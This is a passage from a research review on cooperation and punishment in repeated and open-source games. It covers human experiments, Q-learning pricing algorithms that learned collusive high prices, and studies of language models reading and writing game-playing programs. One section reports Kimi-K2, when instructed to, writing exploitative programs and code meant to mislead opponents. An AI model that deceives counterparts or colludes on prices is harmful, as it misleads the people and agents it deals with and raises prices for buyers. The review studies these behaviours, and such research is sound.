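Against this population, always defecting averages about 1.31 a round and grim trigger about 1.55. Nearly everyone who would cooperate with a cooperator would also punish a defector, so a player who expected punishment would have been right. But in a treatment where the gain from defecting was smaller and δ was 87.5%, an estimated 24% of players always cooperated, even with defectors.

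People don't seem to require that a punishment be credible in the game-theoretic sense. Tit for tat isn't subgame perfect, yet it is one of the strategies subjects use most often. A subgame-perfect alternative, which repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one, is rare. Subjects may just never reach the situations where tit for tat would be a mistake.

Other experiments tested whether people cooperate because of what they expect to happen next. Reuben and Suetens let subjects choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that subjects cooperated more when the game might continue. In the last round, few cooperated even when they knew that their partner was cooperating. Most of the cooperation therefore depended on the prospect of later rounds, not on kindness or a wish to return a favor. Some people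 may still lean towards cooperation for other reasons. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with robot opponents, links a persistent bias towards cooperating to non-cognitive differences between people.

These experiments support the view that people cooperate more when they expect defection to bring punishment. They don't test whether people would punish a harmless change of program, because subjects see only each other's actions and so can't punish a change that leaves those actions the same.

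### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Two firms that repeatedly set prices face a similar dilemma. Both profit if prices stay high, but each could take customers from the other by charging a little less. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether simple learning programs would find a way to keep prices high without being told to.

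They used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Their programs chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round, so each program had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values to learn. After each round, a program updated one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation).

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, the discount factor, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimated value. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, stopping each one when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. This typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

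The programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A price cut set off a temporary punishment, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The programs had no prior knowledge of the market and did not communicate.

High prices alone wouldn't prove that punishment mattered, since badly trained programs might miss a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated each program's best reply to the other. In the setting they studied most closely, both programs played best replies in about half of the sessions, and on average a program fell only 0.2% short of the best possible payoff. When they removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell when the programs gave less weight to future profits. At δ = 0.35, the gain was only 16%, and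 the coarse grid of prices could account for as much as 12%.

So the programs had in effect learned that a price cut would reduce their later profits. But they learned this from repeated price changes, without seeing each other's code. They very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to an offer that leaves a rival's prices unchanged.

### High prices without an explicit threat

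*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that it wouldn't be enough for regulators to ban programs that threaten to punish price cuts, because prices could still be high without them.

In their simplest model, two sellers with no costs compete for a fixed demand of one unit, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The highest possible price is 1. If there are k price levels, no one-round equilibrium uses a price above 2/k, so competition pushes the price close to 0 when k is large.

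Seller 1 uses a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that over many rounds its average profit is at least about as high as it would have been with the best single price, chosen in hindsight. Seller 2 draws its price from the same distribution every round and never reacts to seller 1.

Suppose seller 2's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If seller 1 charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so seller 1's algorithm learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. Seller 2 makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2, so it earns 1/8 on average. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

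Seller 2 can do better with a different distribution. Let it charge at least p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. Seller 1 then earns p × c/p = c at any price in this range, because a lower price sells more often but earns less per sale. With a tiny adjustment, seller 2 can make a price just below 1 seller 1's best choice. Seller 2 then makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and averages

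c ln(1/c),

which is highest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find the same values numerically for up to 200 price levels, but they haven't proved that the pattern holds for every number of levels.

Seller 1 has little reason to switch algorithms because it is already making a best reply to a fixed distribution. Seller 2 can't do much better by switching if seller 1's algorithm also has no *swap regret*, meaning that it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with some other price. The two algorithms then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when either seller could switch to any other pricing algorithm.

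However, "without threats" here means that neither algorithm contains an explicit plan to punish. Under the comparative definition used for program games, seller 1 does punish. If it kept charging almost 1 whatever happened, seller 2 could always charge slightly less and earn nearly 1 instead of 0.37. Seller 2 doesn't do this because seller 1's algorithm would learn to charge less too. Seller 2 therefore still has to expect a response, though one that comes from ordinary profit-seeking. Seller 1 doesn't need to expect punishment, since seller 2 never reacts.

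The result also requires the sellers to use different kinds of algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both use common no-regret methods that favor whatever has worked best on average so far. Earlier work had proved the same when neither seller has swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) builds on this by proposing that regulators audit both sellers for swap regret, which it calls calibrated regret. Seller 2 would fail the audit because it could have earned far more by replacing its high prices with one just below seller 1's. The audit measures missed profits, so regulators don't need to find a threat in anyone's code.

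This work weakens the claim that high prices require deliberate threats. It doesn't test beliefs about readable programs, because the sellers respond to each other's prices, not their code.

### Language models that read programs

Rewriting a program without changing its behavior is harmless only if the rival can tell that the behavior is the same. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can judge a program's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates.

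The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. A program that compares text would treat each rewritten strategy as a different program, but the models usually predicted correctly what the strategy would do. The models made more mistakes on strategies that use random choices, which also cause problems for programs that rely on simulation.

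All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The test also measured only prediction, and a model that correctly predicts that two programs will cooperate might still treat them differently.

Players may eventually be able to prove how each other's programs will behave, which would give them more certainty than predicting it. Duclaux and colleagues proved how every pair of programs in their library would play. They wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced the rest. With such proofs, players could confirm that a change to another player's program was harmless before deciding how to respond. But the agent only proved what given programs would do, and did not decide which program to submit.

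### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each wrote a program, and the programs played a ten-round game. The programs could read each other's code. Before writing its next program, each copy could inspect its opponent's previous program and the history of play. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

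The experiments used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own color and loses 2 if the opponent takes one of that color. The model received one of three instructions: maximize its payoff, maximize its payoff without deception or exploitation, or use deception where it would help.

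Another language model, GPT-4o, classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one.

| Instruction to the model | What its programs mostly did |
|---|---|
| Maximize payoff | Mixed defense with attempts to exploit weaknesses |
| Maximize payoff without deception or exploitation | Defended against the opponent's tactics and sometimes copied its code, but rarely tried to exploit it |
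| Use deception where helpful | Tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and sometimes included code meant to mislead |

Programs written under the deceptive instruction didn't earn much more than their opponents. Those written under the cooperative instruction lost a modest amount to the other two types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2 increasingly wrote simple variants of tit for tat, which punish defection. It also wrote programs that exploit opponents.

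Kimi-K2's programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage. They read it much less after that, but the model kept adapting. From the second stage on, only 9.9% of its programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program. Kimi-K2 mostly studied the opponent between games and wrote programs that responded to actions during them. A program that ignores the other's code can't punish an extra space in it, or an offer that has no effect on play, but the model could still respond to such a change when it wrote its next program.

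Human programmers have also found code-reading difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which analyzing other programs proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Organizers of a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which of the three instructions would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximization took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three instructions, so a population that resists the other two might still lose to a program that nobody tried.

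The experiment is relevant to the belief that exploitation will meet resistance, but it can't distinguish punishment through code from punishment through later play, because the programs play ten rounds together and the model rewrites them afterwards. The classification also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a program that blocks an attempt to exploit it and one that reacts badly to a harmless offer could both count as defensive.

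Later work has changed how the models receive or revise strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret an opponent's code, but improves the programs through written feedback instead of relying mainly on prompts. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret. Prose allows even more ways to express the same strategy than code does, so it would be useful to know whether the model treats equivalent versions alike.

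Models can also cooperate without reading each other's strategies. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had language models choose output levels in a market and share a network's resources. When the prompts covered several rounds and described a game in which both sides could gain, the models tended to cooperate instead of settling on the Nash equilibrium. They might cooperate because they expect other players to respond in later rounds, or because the wording suggests cooperation. Yao and colleagues caution that their results depend on the prompts and models.

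### An experiment on the no-punishment assumption

None of these experiments compares how players respond to a program with and without an offer to renegotiate, and no study appears to have tested the no-punishment assumption directly. A test would be fairly simple in the Scheduling Game, because researchers can run a submitted program against any number of opponents.

Participants, either people or language models, would write programs for player 2. They would know that they might meet many different programs, including some that offer to renegotiate. The researchers would then run each submission against three versions of the same opponent:

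1. the original program;
2. the original with its variables renamed and a comment added;
3. the original with an offer to meet in slot 3 after a missed meeting.

Suppose the original always picks slot 1. A submission punishes the offer if it picks slot 1 against the first two versions and slot 2 against the third. It punishes any change in the text if it picks slot 1 only against the first. It punishes neither change if it picks the same slot against all three. The researchers would leave out cases where both programs make the same offer, since the assumption covers only programs that fail to agree.

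The assumption is about what players believe, so a second group would write programs for player 1 and estimate how often the offer would be punished. The researchers could pay them for accurate estimates. Even if none of 300 submitted programs punished the offer, the true rate could still be about 1%, so no experiment of this kind could justify complete certainty that the offer is safe. But player 1 may not need certainty if acceptance is likely enough compared with punishment, and the experiment could measure both rates.

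To detect Finnveden's problem, in which the prospect of a fallback changes the program that player 2 writes, researchers would need to compare separate groups of participants. Running the same submission against different opponents wouldn't detect it, because the program stays the same. The researchers could give every participant the earlier example, in which 60% of opponents give way to a demand for slot 2 and the rest accept only the coin toss, and ask for one policy towards all opponents. A refused demand would leave both players with nothing in the first group and lead to slot 3 in the second, so insisting would be a better policy than the coin toss only in the second group. If participants insisted more often in that group, the fallback would have made them bargain harder. A third group could test the proposed repair by facing opponents who withdraw the fallback from anyone who bargains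 harder because of it.
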